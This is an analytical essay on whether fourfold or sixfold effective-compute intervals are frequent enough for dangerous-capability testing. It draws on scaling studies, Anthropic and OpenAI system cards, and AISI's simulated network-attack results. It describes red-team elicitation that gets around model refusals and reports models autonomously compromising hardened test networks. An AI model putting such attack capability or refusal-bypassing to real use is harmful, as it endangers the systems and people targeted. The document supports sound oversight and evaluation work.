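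Schaeffer and colleagues developed the formula in response to a claim that large models gain some abilities without warning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller models don't, and if it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples from published work. In a typical example, models score no better than chance until compute reaches some level, then score well above chance.

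Test scores would not show in advance that such an ability was going to appear. But the examples are limited evidence about intervals of 4x or 6x, because the models being compared were so far apart in compute.

| Ability | Compute without it | Compute with it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 4–5 digit numbers (GPT-3) | 2.3 × 10^22 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 13x |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (PaLM) | 2.9 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 9x |
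| Beating chance on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects (three model families) | about 10^22 | 3–5 × 10^23 | 30–50x |

A fourfold rule would have required at least one test in each of these gaps, and at least two in the last. The data published by Wei and colleagues do not show whether those tests would have found abilities developing gradually or appearing all at once.

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the models. They tested four versions of GPT-3 on arithmetic. Ability seemed to appear suddenly under exact-match scoring, which counts an answer with one wrong digit as a complete failure. When they rescored the same answers by the number of tokens that would need correcting, the scores improved smoothly with model size. They also repeated the exact-match scoring with many more questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance,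 which the earlier tests had been too short to detect.

Schaeffer and colleagues also surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had identified there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Neither rule gives partial credit. They also produced an apparently emergent ability deliberately, by taking image-recognition networks that improved smoothly and counting a success only if the network classified several images in a row correctly.

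Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six of the tasks improved even while scores stayed near chance. But they thought that scoring without partial credit was "at best an incomplete explanation" for the jumps, because some occurred on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to get right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is also abrupt, since a small shift in probability can change which option the model ranks highest. When they scored the probabilities that one model family, LaMDA, gave to each option, the jumps disappeared.

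That reply doesn't seem to work everywhere. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) applied the same kind of probability scoring to MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, C-Eval. Performance still stayed flat until the models' loss fell below a certain level, then improved. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists several other tasks that still show a jump when the metric is changed, including translation from the phonetic alphabet. It also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps, which divides the total rise by a typical difference between neighbouring models. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence. If those models were 4x apart in compute, a developer would have seen a 70-point gain from one test to the next.

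*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the existence of emergent abilities in language models as contested. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the examples published by then were probably artefacts, but they did not claim that language models cannot have such abilities.

Both sides of the dispute accept that success on a whole task can climb steeply with scale, so much of their disagreement doesn't affect the choice of interval. They differ over whether something measurable improves first, and an alert threshold depends on that. The evidence favours Schaeffer and colleagues on arithmetic and other tasks made of many small steps, but less so on broad exams such as MMLU, where ability seems to start improving only at a certain scale.

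The tipping points on MMLU and C-Eval would be a problem for the size of the interval, but they would be fairly good evidence for effective compute as a measure. If an ability starts to improve at a particular loss, then a scale based on loss is the right one for locating that point, and the developer has to test often enough around it.

### Scoring a task that is only dangerous when finished

For many dangerous tasks, the harm depends on finishing, so an all-or-nothing score tracks it better than partial credit does. An attempt to make a pathogen produces no pathogen if it fails at the ninth of ten steps, and an intrusion that stops at the last password yields no data. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from Schaeffer and colleagues that developers should give partial credit on these tasks and stop worrying about jumps. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues more generally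 that the choice of metric also depends on what it means to have mastered the task.

Partial credit is more useful for forecasting than pass/fail scoring. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the simplest case, in which an underlying score rises linearly with the logarithm of scale and a model passes only if its score reaches a set mark. The pass rate jumps while the score rises steadily. A developer that can measure the score can build the buffer Anthropic originally wanted. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 points and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute. A sixfold buffer equals 7.8 points, so the alert should be set at 52.2. A model just below the alert gains 6 points from a fourfold increase and reaches 58.2, which leaves 1.8 points for new post-training methods and any training that continues during the tests.

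The all-or-nothing score can also make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers can help the model and try more than once. Suppose someone with a little expertise can repair any one failed step in the ten-step task. A model with q = 0.80 finishes 11% of the time alone and 38% of the time with this help. At q = 0.90, the help raises the rate from 35% to 74%. Repeated attempts have a similar effect if failure has few consequences, as under the ten-try rule in Anthropic's first tests. Developers therefore need to decide whether they are measuring the success of the model alone or of an attacker using it before they can say how much compute separates a model from the threshold.

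### How accurately researchers have predicted scores

David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) gives an early measure of the prediction errors a developer should expect when setting a buffer. Owen tested how well curves fitted to weaker models predicted the performance of stronger ones, using results from eleven model architectures across five orders of magnitude of compute. Over a tenfold increase in compute, predictions of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks, were off by an average of 6 percentage points, and predictions for individual BIG-Bench tasks were off by an average of 18.

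The figures below for shorter steps assume that errors grow in proportion to distance on a logarithmic scale. This is a guess, and probably an optimistic one, since some of the error comes from noise present at any distance.

| Predicted score | Error over 10x (Owen) | Implied error over 6x | Implied error over 4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over many tasks | 6 points | 5 points | 4 points |
| Single task | 18 points | 14 points | 11 points |

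Averages are easier to predict because errors on different tasks partly cancel out. Capability thresholds usually depend on a few particular tasks, so the second row is the relevant one. In the example with the 60-point danger line, the fourfold step left a margin of 1.8 points. On a test where scores climbed five times as fast, it would leave about 9. Both margins are smaller than the implied 14-point error in predicting a single task at six times the compute. A developer could use such a forecast to place its alert, but couldn't confidently claim that the alert was 6x away from danger rather than 3x or 12x.

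Owen's tasks were mostly short questions, and the models predate the recent emphasis on reasoning and on agents that work for hours. Performance on longer tasks with more steps could easily be harder to predict. But a developer predicting its own models' performance knows exactly how it trained each one, whereas Owen had to combine results from different organisations.

Some of the error may be impossible to remove, because two training runs with the same compute can turn out differently. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models that learned tasks such as adding longer numbers than they had seen in training. The researchers varied only the random seed, which sets chance details of training such as a model's starting values. The models fell into two groups, one much better than the other, with few in between. They still formed two groups when scored with a continuous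 metric, the model's worst loss on any token of the answer, so the scoring rule alone can't explain the split.

This matters because a developer usually trains its largest model only once. Suppose that 30% of runs at one level of compute would produce the better kind of model, and 60% would at four times that level. The average over many runs would rise gradually, but a developer that does one run at each level has a 42% chance of getting the worse kind first and the better kind second, which it would see as a sudden jump. Testing more often during the second run might catch the change as it happened, but extrapolating from the first model would not. It is unclear whether frontier models vary this much between runs, because the experiments used small models and narrow tasks.

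### Gains that only larger models can use

Wei and colleagues also give examples of techniques that work only above a certain scale. Chain-of-thought prompting did no better than ordinary prompting on maths problems until the LaMDA models were trained with about 10^23 operations. Fine-tuning to follow instructions lowered performance in models trained with 7 × 10^21 operations or fewer, and raised it in models trained with about 10^23, roughly fourteen times as many.

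This complicates the condition for a safe interval, r × p ≤ b, which treats growth in compute (r) and gains from new post-training methods (p) as separate factors. A developer that tried chain-of-thought prompting on a small model would have measured no gain and set p to 1. After enough extra training, the same technique would have helped considerably, so part of p would have appeared only as compute grew. A developer can allow for this by assuming a larger p than it has measured, but it would have to guess how much larger.

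The scale at which an ability appears also varies. The first study needed a model with 68 billion parameters for instruction-following, but other researchers soon got similar results with 11 billion. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, despite having more parameters and using more compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data and changes in architecture may explain this. Such improvements would raise PaLM's effective compute only if they also showed up in the general measure used to compare the models, and an advantage confined to 14 of more than 200 tasks might barely change that measure.

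## Capability gains between successive releases

Released models are a more direct test of the intervals than scaling experiments, because developers wrote the rules with these models in mind. But developers rarely publish how much effective compute separates one release from the next. In two cases, Anthropic stated that an increase was below its fourfold trigger and also published test scores, so outsiders can see how much each model gained without triggering a full assessment.

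### A large gain below the fourfold trigger

The first case is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, a few months after Claude 3 Opus. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, the new model solved 64% of the problems on an internal coding evaluation, and Opus solved 38%. For each problem, the model received a plain-language description of a bug fix or new feature, taken from a real change to an open-source program. It could search and edit files, run code and correct its mistakes, but it succeeded only if its solution passed tests it couldn't see. Anthropic nevertheless determined that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less than 4x ahead of Opus in effective compute, so its policy did not require a full assessment.

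The rise from 38% to 64% is a gain of 26 percentage points. The new score is 1.7 times the old one, so a commenter who called this a near doubling somewhat overstated it. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rose from 0.61 to 1.78, or 2.9 times. Odds are useful for comparing gains at different points on the scale, since a rise from 90% to 95% adds only five points but halves the failures. Anthropic did not give the number of problems, but chance is an unlikely explanation, because even with only 50 problems a 26-point gap would be about 2.7 standard errors.

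The commenter thought that the coding evaluation was a particularly valid test of skills relevant to autonomous replication, and that the fourfold threshold was therefore probably too large. Anthropic assessed the model's autonomy with similar tests, which supports the first point. Its 2023 policy had set the alert for autonomous replication at half of the sample tasks. Those tasks were different, but on a test with results like those of the coding evaluation, Opus would have been well below a 50% alert and its successor well above it. The compute rule would not have required anyone to check.

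The commenter did not know whether Anthropic had expected the jump, and suggested that the company use its main metric to make falsifiable predictions of each model's scores on dangerous-capability evaluations. If any score came out at least 10% higher than predicted, Anthropic would reconsider both the prediction method and the threshold. This seems a good idea, because test results could then provide evidence against the chosen interval.

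A margin of 10 points would trigger many reviews, though. Owen found an average error for single tasks that scales down to about 11 points for a fourfold step. If errors of that size follow a normal distribution, about 23% of scores will exceed their prediction by 10 points or more. With five independent tests, there is a nearly three in four chance that at least one score will exceed its prediction by that much. A company could choose a wider margin or act only when several tests exceed their predictions together. Frequent reviews might also be tolerable, since each would require a second look at the method rather than a full round of testing.

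Anthropic said the gains in risk-related areas were consistent with the incremental training and elicitation techniques it had applied. It said this after testing the model and gave no figures for those areas, so the statement doesn't show whether Anthropic's measure of effective compute would have predicted a rise from 38% to 64%.

### Two threefold steps that hide a ninefold one

A second commenter objected that effective compute becomes misleading when a company changes how it divides training compute between a model's size and its data. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For a fixed amount of compute, a model does best with about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal after a DeepMind model. Companies often "overtrain" a smaller model on far more data than this, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Claude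 3.5 Sonnet cost less than Opus, so the commenter thought Sonnet was probably more overtrained.

The commenter's example has three models. N is the number of parameters in the first.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, Chinchilla-optimal | N | 20N | 120N² | Baseline |
| Second, overtrained | N/3 | 180N | 360N² | About the same |
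| Third, Chinchilla-optimal | 3N | 60N | 1,080N² | Much better |

Each step triples the compute, so neither reaches fourfold. But the whole improvement comes in the second step, and it is as large as that from a ninefold increase in compute between two Chinchilla-optimal models.

Under Anthropic's rule, the developer counts from the last model it fully assessed. If it skips assessing the second model in the example, as the rule allows, the third has nine times the compute of the first and an assessment is due. The ninefold increase does not trigger an assessment only if the developer fully assessed the second model, perhaps because a time limit had expired, and restarted the count from there.

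Another participant replied that effective compute is meant to account for this kind of change. If the first two models perform equally well, they have the same effective compute, and the third is 9x ahead of both. The objector answered that researchers usually calculate it differently. They compare two architectures, each at its best ratio of data to parameters, find how many times less compute the newer one needs, and multiply its raw compute by that factor. For example, one improved transformer needs about a fifth as much compute as the original design. This method still places the overtrained model 3x ahead of the first.

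Anthropic's own definitions support the reply because they are based on performance. However, the addendum doesn't explain which method the company used to reach its verdict on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The participant who defended the concept had not seen a detailed description either.

### The multiple depends on the test

A definition based on performance still leaves open which tests to use. Anthropic also published scores for Claude 3 Sonnet, a smaller model from the same family as Opus, which allow a rough check. The check assumes that Opus had four times the effective compute of Claude 3 Sonnet (the true figure is not public), and that the log-odds on each test rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. The gain from Claude 3 Sonnet to Opus then shows the effect of a fourfold increase on that test. The last column below uses this to convert the further gain from Opus to Claude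 3.5 Sonnet into a multiple of effective compute.

| Test | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Implied increase over Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 78.3% | 86.8% | 88.7% | 1.5x |
| MATH, mathematical problems | 43.1% | 60.1% | 71.1% | 2.7x |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 40.4% | 50.4% | 59.4% | 3.5x |
| HumanEval, short Python programs | 73.0% | 84.9% | 92.0% | 3.9x |
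| Internal agentic coding evaluation | 21% | 38% | 64% | 5.9x |

These figures put the same release 1.5x ahead of Opus on one test and almost 6x ahead on another. Changing the invented fourfold gap would change these multiples but not their order. MMLU probably understates the gain a little, because scores near 90% leave little room for improvement. On the agentic coding evaluation, the release is less than 4x ahead of Opus only if Opus was less than about 3x ahead of Claude 3 Sonnet.

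Anthropic may have been right that the model was less than 4x ahead on a general measure, and the commenter may have been right that it had gained more than 4x on a test closely related to the danger. If so, the main problem was the choice of measure rather than the size of the interval. A developer that relied on MMLU would not have reached even OpenAI's twofold trigger.

The compute rule did not determine what Anthropic did in practice. Anthropic tested the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and measured how much it helped non-experts with related tasks. It also gave the model capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, tested its autonomy on software problems, and used internal techniques to get around its refusals. Anthropic set a conservative score for each area in advance, and the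 model exceeded none of them. If it had, the company's plan was to convene its responsible scaling officer, evaluation leads and outside experts to decide whether to test further or strengthen its safeguards.

The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tested a near-final version of the model before release, and METR did an initial study of its autonomy. When Anthropic upgraded the model that autumn, the US and UK institutes tested it jointly before release and METR assessed it again, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. Anthropic said one reason for the voluntary tests in June was that it still had a lot to learn about how often to run them.

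### A small gain below the same trigger

Anthropic applied the fourfold rule again in August 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.1 about three months after Claude Opus 4. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) states that the new model met neither the compute condition nor the time condition for a full assessment. Anthropic ran automated tests anyway, but it did not run trials with human participants or have experts probe the model. This time it published the results for both models side by side.

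| Test | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Creative biology questions | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| First virology task | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Second virology task | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Hard software problems solved, of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Best speed-up of low-level chip code | 72.7x | 58.5x |
| Average best speed-up of language-model training | 2.99x | 2.84x |
| Cyber challenges solved, of 35 | 16 | 18 |

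From Opus 4 to Opus 4.1, the odds of solving a hard software problem rose by a factor of 1.2 and the odds on the cyber challenges by 1.3, compared with 2.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its coding evaluation. Opus 4.1 did slightly worse on several of the AI-research tasks, which Anthropic attributed to ordinary fluctuation. This seems right, because scores for the same model also vary between reports. Anthropic's earlier *System Card* (2025) for the Claude 4 models gave Opus 4 a score of 0.45 on the creative biology questions, and its two published scores differ by more than the scores for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

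Both releases were labelled "below 4x" in effective compute, yet one brought a large gain on a relevant test and the other hardly any. The label covers everything from 1.01x to 3.99x. Anthropic must have had some estimate behind each label, and readers would have learned much more if it had published those estimates, even as wide ranges.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement* that there has to be some threshold for a full round of testing, because nobody wants a minor update to require one. He welcomed the voluntary tests of Opus 4.1. Automated tests are easy enough to run on every release, and they could provide a check on the compute estimate. In 2024 such a check would have shown a 26-point gain on a relevant test and given Anthropic a reason to test further.

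### Compute and danger ratings at OpenAI

Across OpenAI's releases, effective compute has sometimes grown more than capability and sometimes less. This comparison relies on broad risk ratings, and OpenAI has not published its training compute. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was OpenAI's largest model at the time, and outside observers estimated that it used roughly ten times the training compute of GPT-4. A tenfold increase includes three doublings, so the twofold rule, which OpenAI had not yet dropped, would have required several assessments along the way. OpenAI rated the finished model a medium risk for biological and chemical weapons and a low risk for cyberattacks and autonomy.

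OpenAI had already given the same ratings to o1, which it released in full in December 2024. It had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering, and it had rated GPT-4o, its earlier general-purpose model, a low risk for biological weapons. Training a model to reason thus raised the biology rating from low to medium, and the rating stayed at medium after a far larger pretraining run. A measure of effective compute that covered only pretraining would have registered the larger run but missed the reasoning training that raised the rating.

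GPT-5 followed in August 2025. In September, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI nevertheless treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as a high biological risk, as a precaution. The company had revised its definitions of the risk levels in the meantime, which may explain part of the change from medium to high. Still, GPT-5 would not have set off a trigger based on raw compute. Its effective compute would have shown an increase only if OpenAI had counted gains from reinforcement learning and other post-training.

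### The model that Anthropic could not clear

Claude Opus 4 is the clearest case of models going from below a biological capability threshold to possibly reaching it within a single generation. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 under its ordinary safeguards. After a full assessment in May, it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and it released the model with stronger safeguards. It judged that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, did not need them.

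Much of the evidence came from a trial described in Anthropic's system card. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Staff from Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 2.53, compared with 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 1.53 for Sonnet 3.7.

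Anthropic had decided that a factor of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below both figures but too close to the lower one for Anthropic to rule out danger. The trial's uncertainty is larger than the gap between these limits. Anthropic gave the internet-only score as 25%, plus or minus 13 points. If the true score was 38%, the factor for Opus 4 would be 1.7, and if it was 12%, the factor would be 5.3. A trial this small can help justify caution, but it can't show whether a model would need 2x or 6x the effective compute to reach a threshold.

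The limits are also hard to interpret. Ho and Berg, two researchers at Epoch AI, pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025) that five times a baseline of 25% is 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%. Zach Stein-Perlman called the trial's thresholds absurd in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He complained more generally that developers set thresholds without explaining what they mean.

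Other tests comparing Opus 4 with Sonnet 3.7 had mixed results, and no single multiple of effective compute could describe all the changes. According to Stein-Perlman, Opus 4 solved two of four network-intrusion challenges, while Sonnet 3.7 had solved none. Opus 4 scored 0.45 on creative biology, compared with 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7, a difference within the margin of error. It did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7, although Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

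Anthropic also tested several versions of each model from different points in training. Some did better on weapons tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests, so testing at only one point might have measured cyber ability at its peak but biological ability below its peak. The company therefore compiled the scores that any version had achieved into its final report. This is a sensible precaution that doesn't require the developer to know which kind of ability effective compute tracks.

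### Biology tests that no longer register gains

Ho and Berg found that biology benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with automatic marking) made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the publicly described benchmarks. By mid-2025, they clearly outscored the experts on most of them and were approaching perfect scores.

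A saturated test makes the interval between two models look safer than it is. Models that score 96% and 97% will look almost the same, whether the second had 1.1x or 10x the effective compute of the first. Dangerous capabilities can keep growing after scores stop rising. Anthropic wrote that tests of creative biology could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes mask the crossing of an important threshold, so it did not treat a score similar to the previous model's as strong evidence of safety. The risk of missing a threshold is greater when a developer compares each model only with the one before it.

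Whether the Virology Capabilities Test is "saturated" depends on the definition. The test covers practical problems in laboratory work, and expert virologists score an average of 22.1% on questions in their own areas. Anthropic considered it saturated because Sonnet 3.7 had already outscored the experts, so a high score could no longer distinguish an acceptable model from a dangerous one. Ho and Berg considered it the only one of the three most common benchmarks that was not saturated, because models were still far from a perfect score. A test in this position can still measure the gain between releases, even though it no longer works as an alert.

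Scores beyond the expert level are also weaker evidence of danger than low scores are of safety. Ho and Berg argue that poor results are a good sign that a model adds little risk, while good results are highly ambiguous, since written questions don't test hands-on skill or access to a laboratory. For example, according to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI's o3 came close to saturating one of four biology evaluations and matched or substantially outperformed experts on the others. OpenAI still concluded that the model was not dangerous enough to need the stronger safeguards, but did not explain why.

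The obvious remedy is a harder test, but then there is no earlier score to compare with the new one. Earlier scores can also change. While preparing the Opus 4.1 addendum, Anthropic found an error in its earlier scores for a test of whether models can design viral DNA that evades DNA suppliers' screening. It corrected two of the criteria for every model, so any comparison of generations based on the original card would have used the wrong figures.

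AI-research scores have a related weakness, because differences in elicitation can exceed the gain between releases. On part of RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, Anthropic measured a rise from 0.21 for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7. Stein-Perlman notes that METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from the older model on the same tasks. Anthropic cautioned that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable. But if even part of the difference between them reflects better elicitation, a gain of 0.03 is very weak evidence of how far apart the models were in capability.

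### Simulated network attacks in 2026

AISI's tests avoid some of these problems because one outside organisation gives the same task to models from several companies. Its main task in early 2026 was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to full control, that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's new model was the first to complete the whole attack. A second set of results came in May, and AISI announced results on a harder network, Zero Energy, in December.

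| Model | Simulated network | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |

Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 attack steps and Mythos Preview an average of 22. The gain between them looks less abrupt by this measure than by the number of complete attacks. A developer with an alert set at half the steps would have acted on Opus 4.6, one model before the first complete attack.

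This is to be expected when a task has many steps. If all 32 steps are equally hard and an attack ends at the first failure, an average of 16 steps corresponds to a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and an average of 22 to about 97.6%. Halving the failure rate per step in this way raises the chance of completing the attack from about 22% to 46%. Both models completed the attack less often than this, probably because some steps were much harder than others and repeatedly stopped the models. Ten attempts per model is also a small sample. If two equally good models completed three attacks between them in twenty attempts, there would be about an 11% chance that one particular model completed all three.

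Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much effective compute separates the two models. Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic evaluated under its 2026 policy, according to hugobowne's summary of the system card, *Section 2*, so no compute trigger applied. A dangerous ability increased substantially between the two releases, but it is unclear from this comparison whether a 4x or 6x rule would have required a test between them.

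### A gain without a new release

A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability does not always require a new release.

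The change from three successes to six is weak evidence by itself, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much in the same direction almost one time in five. The results on Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. Reports can also give different counts for the same model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives GPT-5.5 2 completions of The Last Ones in 10 attempts, while AISI later counted 3 in 10.

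The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Anthropic also gave the newer version to partners. A policy that schedules assessments by release would need to count such updates too. Anthropic has not said what it changed, but a rule based on compute would probably have missed any gain from post-training.

The two versions also confused people comparing companies. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that some observers judged Mythos Preview to be about level with GPT-5.5 because they were using results from the earlier version. Several of the tests were also close to saturation, which hid the newer version's large lead in developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) until newer, harder tests revealed it. A comparison between named models on the same test can therefore be wrong by a large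 margin if nobody records which version was tested.

### From no success to success every time

The steepest change was on Zero Energy, an AISI simulation of a network with strong security controls and no deliberate route through it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run. The models started without login details and had to obtain a protected administrator credential. To do so, they formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulations.

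AISI had spent five months building the test, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure didn't indicate how much additional effective compute a model would need to succeed. The published accounts don't describe how far GPT-5.6 Sol got, but if it often came close, a measure of partial progress might have given a warning, as it did on The Last Ones.

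The perfect score is less alarming than it looks because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and some protections were missing for technical reasons. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned against reading the tests as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. These conditions made the test easier, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same simulated network, so they don't explain the difference between the models unless AISI introduced the mistake after testing that older model.

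GPT-6 Astra already had a perfect record, so success rates no longer distinguish GPT-6.2 Astra from it, but cost and time still do. The median run fell from 42.6 hours and $429 to 15.4 hours and $168, roughly a 2.6-fold reduction in cost. The Jakarta Post gives a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may refer to its fastest run. A developer whose test has saturated could track cost and time until it has a harder test, although a fall in cost does not show that the model can attempt harder attacks.

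### Comparing a new model with the strongest one

Anthropic has replaced the fourfold rule with a capability comparison between models, which doesn't need a compute estimate. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond Mythos Preview, which it had already assessed. Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5, from June, was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation of AI research, and determined that Sonnet 5 had not crossed the AI research threshold.

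Comparing a new model directly with one already assessed has an advantage over using an effective-compute interval. If the new model is no better at anything relevant, it doesn't matter whether its abilities came from more compute, better data or post-training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have failed this test because it outperformed Claude 3 Opus across the board.

However, the condition "at anything relevant" is demanding. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that Opus 4.8 outperformed Mythos Preview on two tests of chemical and biological risk, one on evading DNA screening and one on predicting properties of RNA. Anthropic had relied on Opus 4.8's overall position to justify not writing a new report on its risks. The objection is fair, though the two better results could be due to chance. If a slightly weaker model has a 10% chance of beating a stronger one on any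 test, it will win two out of twenty on average. Anthropic could settle the question by repeating those two tests with more attempts.

A developer also can't use a comparison of this kind to decide when to stop a training run and test, because it has to build and measure the new model first. When no assessed model is stronger than the new one, as was the case with Mythos Preview, the developer again has to decide how large a gain it can accept between assessments.

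## Independent trend series converted into gain per interval

Comparing releases can't show how much a typical fourfold or sixfold increase in effective compute adds, because the size of the increase between releases is rarely public. Long-run trends can give an average instead. If effective compute grows by a known factor each year, we can calculate how long each interval lasts. Multiplying that time by the rate of improvement that outside organisations have measured gives the average gain per interval.

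### How long an interval lasts

Anthropic's estimate of 35x a year is the product of three factors. Between about 2018 and May 2024, the compute used to train frontier models grew 4.2x a year, and better algorithms contributed a further 2.8x a year. Anthropic took both figures from Epoch AI's research and multiplied them by its own informal estimate of 3x for post-training. Without post-training, the total is about 11.8x a year.

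Anthropic made the estimate to define a capability threshold, not to set its testing interval. A model would cross the threshold if it could help produce two years' worth of average growth in one year, which is 35², or roughly 1,000x. But the same figure shows how long an interval lasts, because growth compounds:

**time per interval in years = ln(r) / ln(yearly growth factor)**

For a fourfold interval at 35x a year, this is 1.386 / 3.555 = 0.39 years, or 4.7 months.

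| Assessment interval | At 35x a year | At 11.8x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2.3 months | 3.4 months |
| 4x | 4.7 months | 6.7 months |
| 6x | 6.0 months | 8.7 months |

These times, and the gains calculated from them below, are arithmetic on published estimates and not measurements.

The column to use depends on the definition of effective compute. The 35x rate suits a measure that includes post-training, as Anthropic's 2023 definition partly did. The 11.8x rate suits Anthropic's 2025 definition, which covered only pretrained models. Post-training, which the 2025 definition doesn't count, adds about 1.9x during the 6.7 months of a fourfold interval, so the model's total growth is about 7.4x.

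### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving at long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, so a model with a two-hour horizon may take much less than two hours to finish a task that takes humans two hours.

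METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated tracker, explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. It then runs a model on each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

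**p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In an analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, and the model's 80% horizon was a little over one hour. That implies a β of about 0.6, so tasks must be roughly a tenth as long for the success rate to rise from 50% to 80%.

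In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The longest time horizon achieved by any model had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

### Growth in time horizon per interval

An interval multiplies the horizon by 2 raised to the number of doublings that fit into it:

**gain = 2^(time per interval / doubling time)**

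A fourfold interval at 35x a year lasts 142 days. With a 131-day doubling time, that is 1.09 doublings, or a gain of 2.1x.

| Interval and yearly growth in effective compute | 196-day doubling (since 2019) | 131-day doubling (since 2023) | 89-day doubling (since 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x, at 35x a year | 1.3x | 1.5x | 1.7x |
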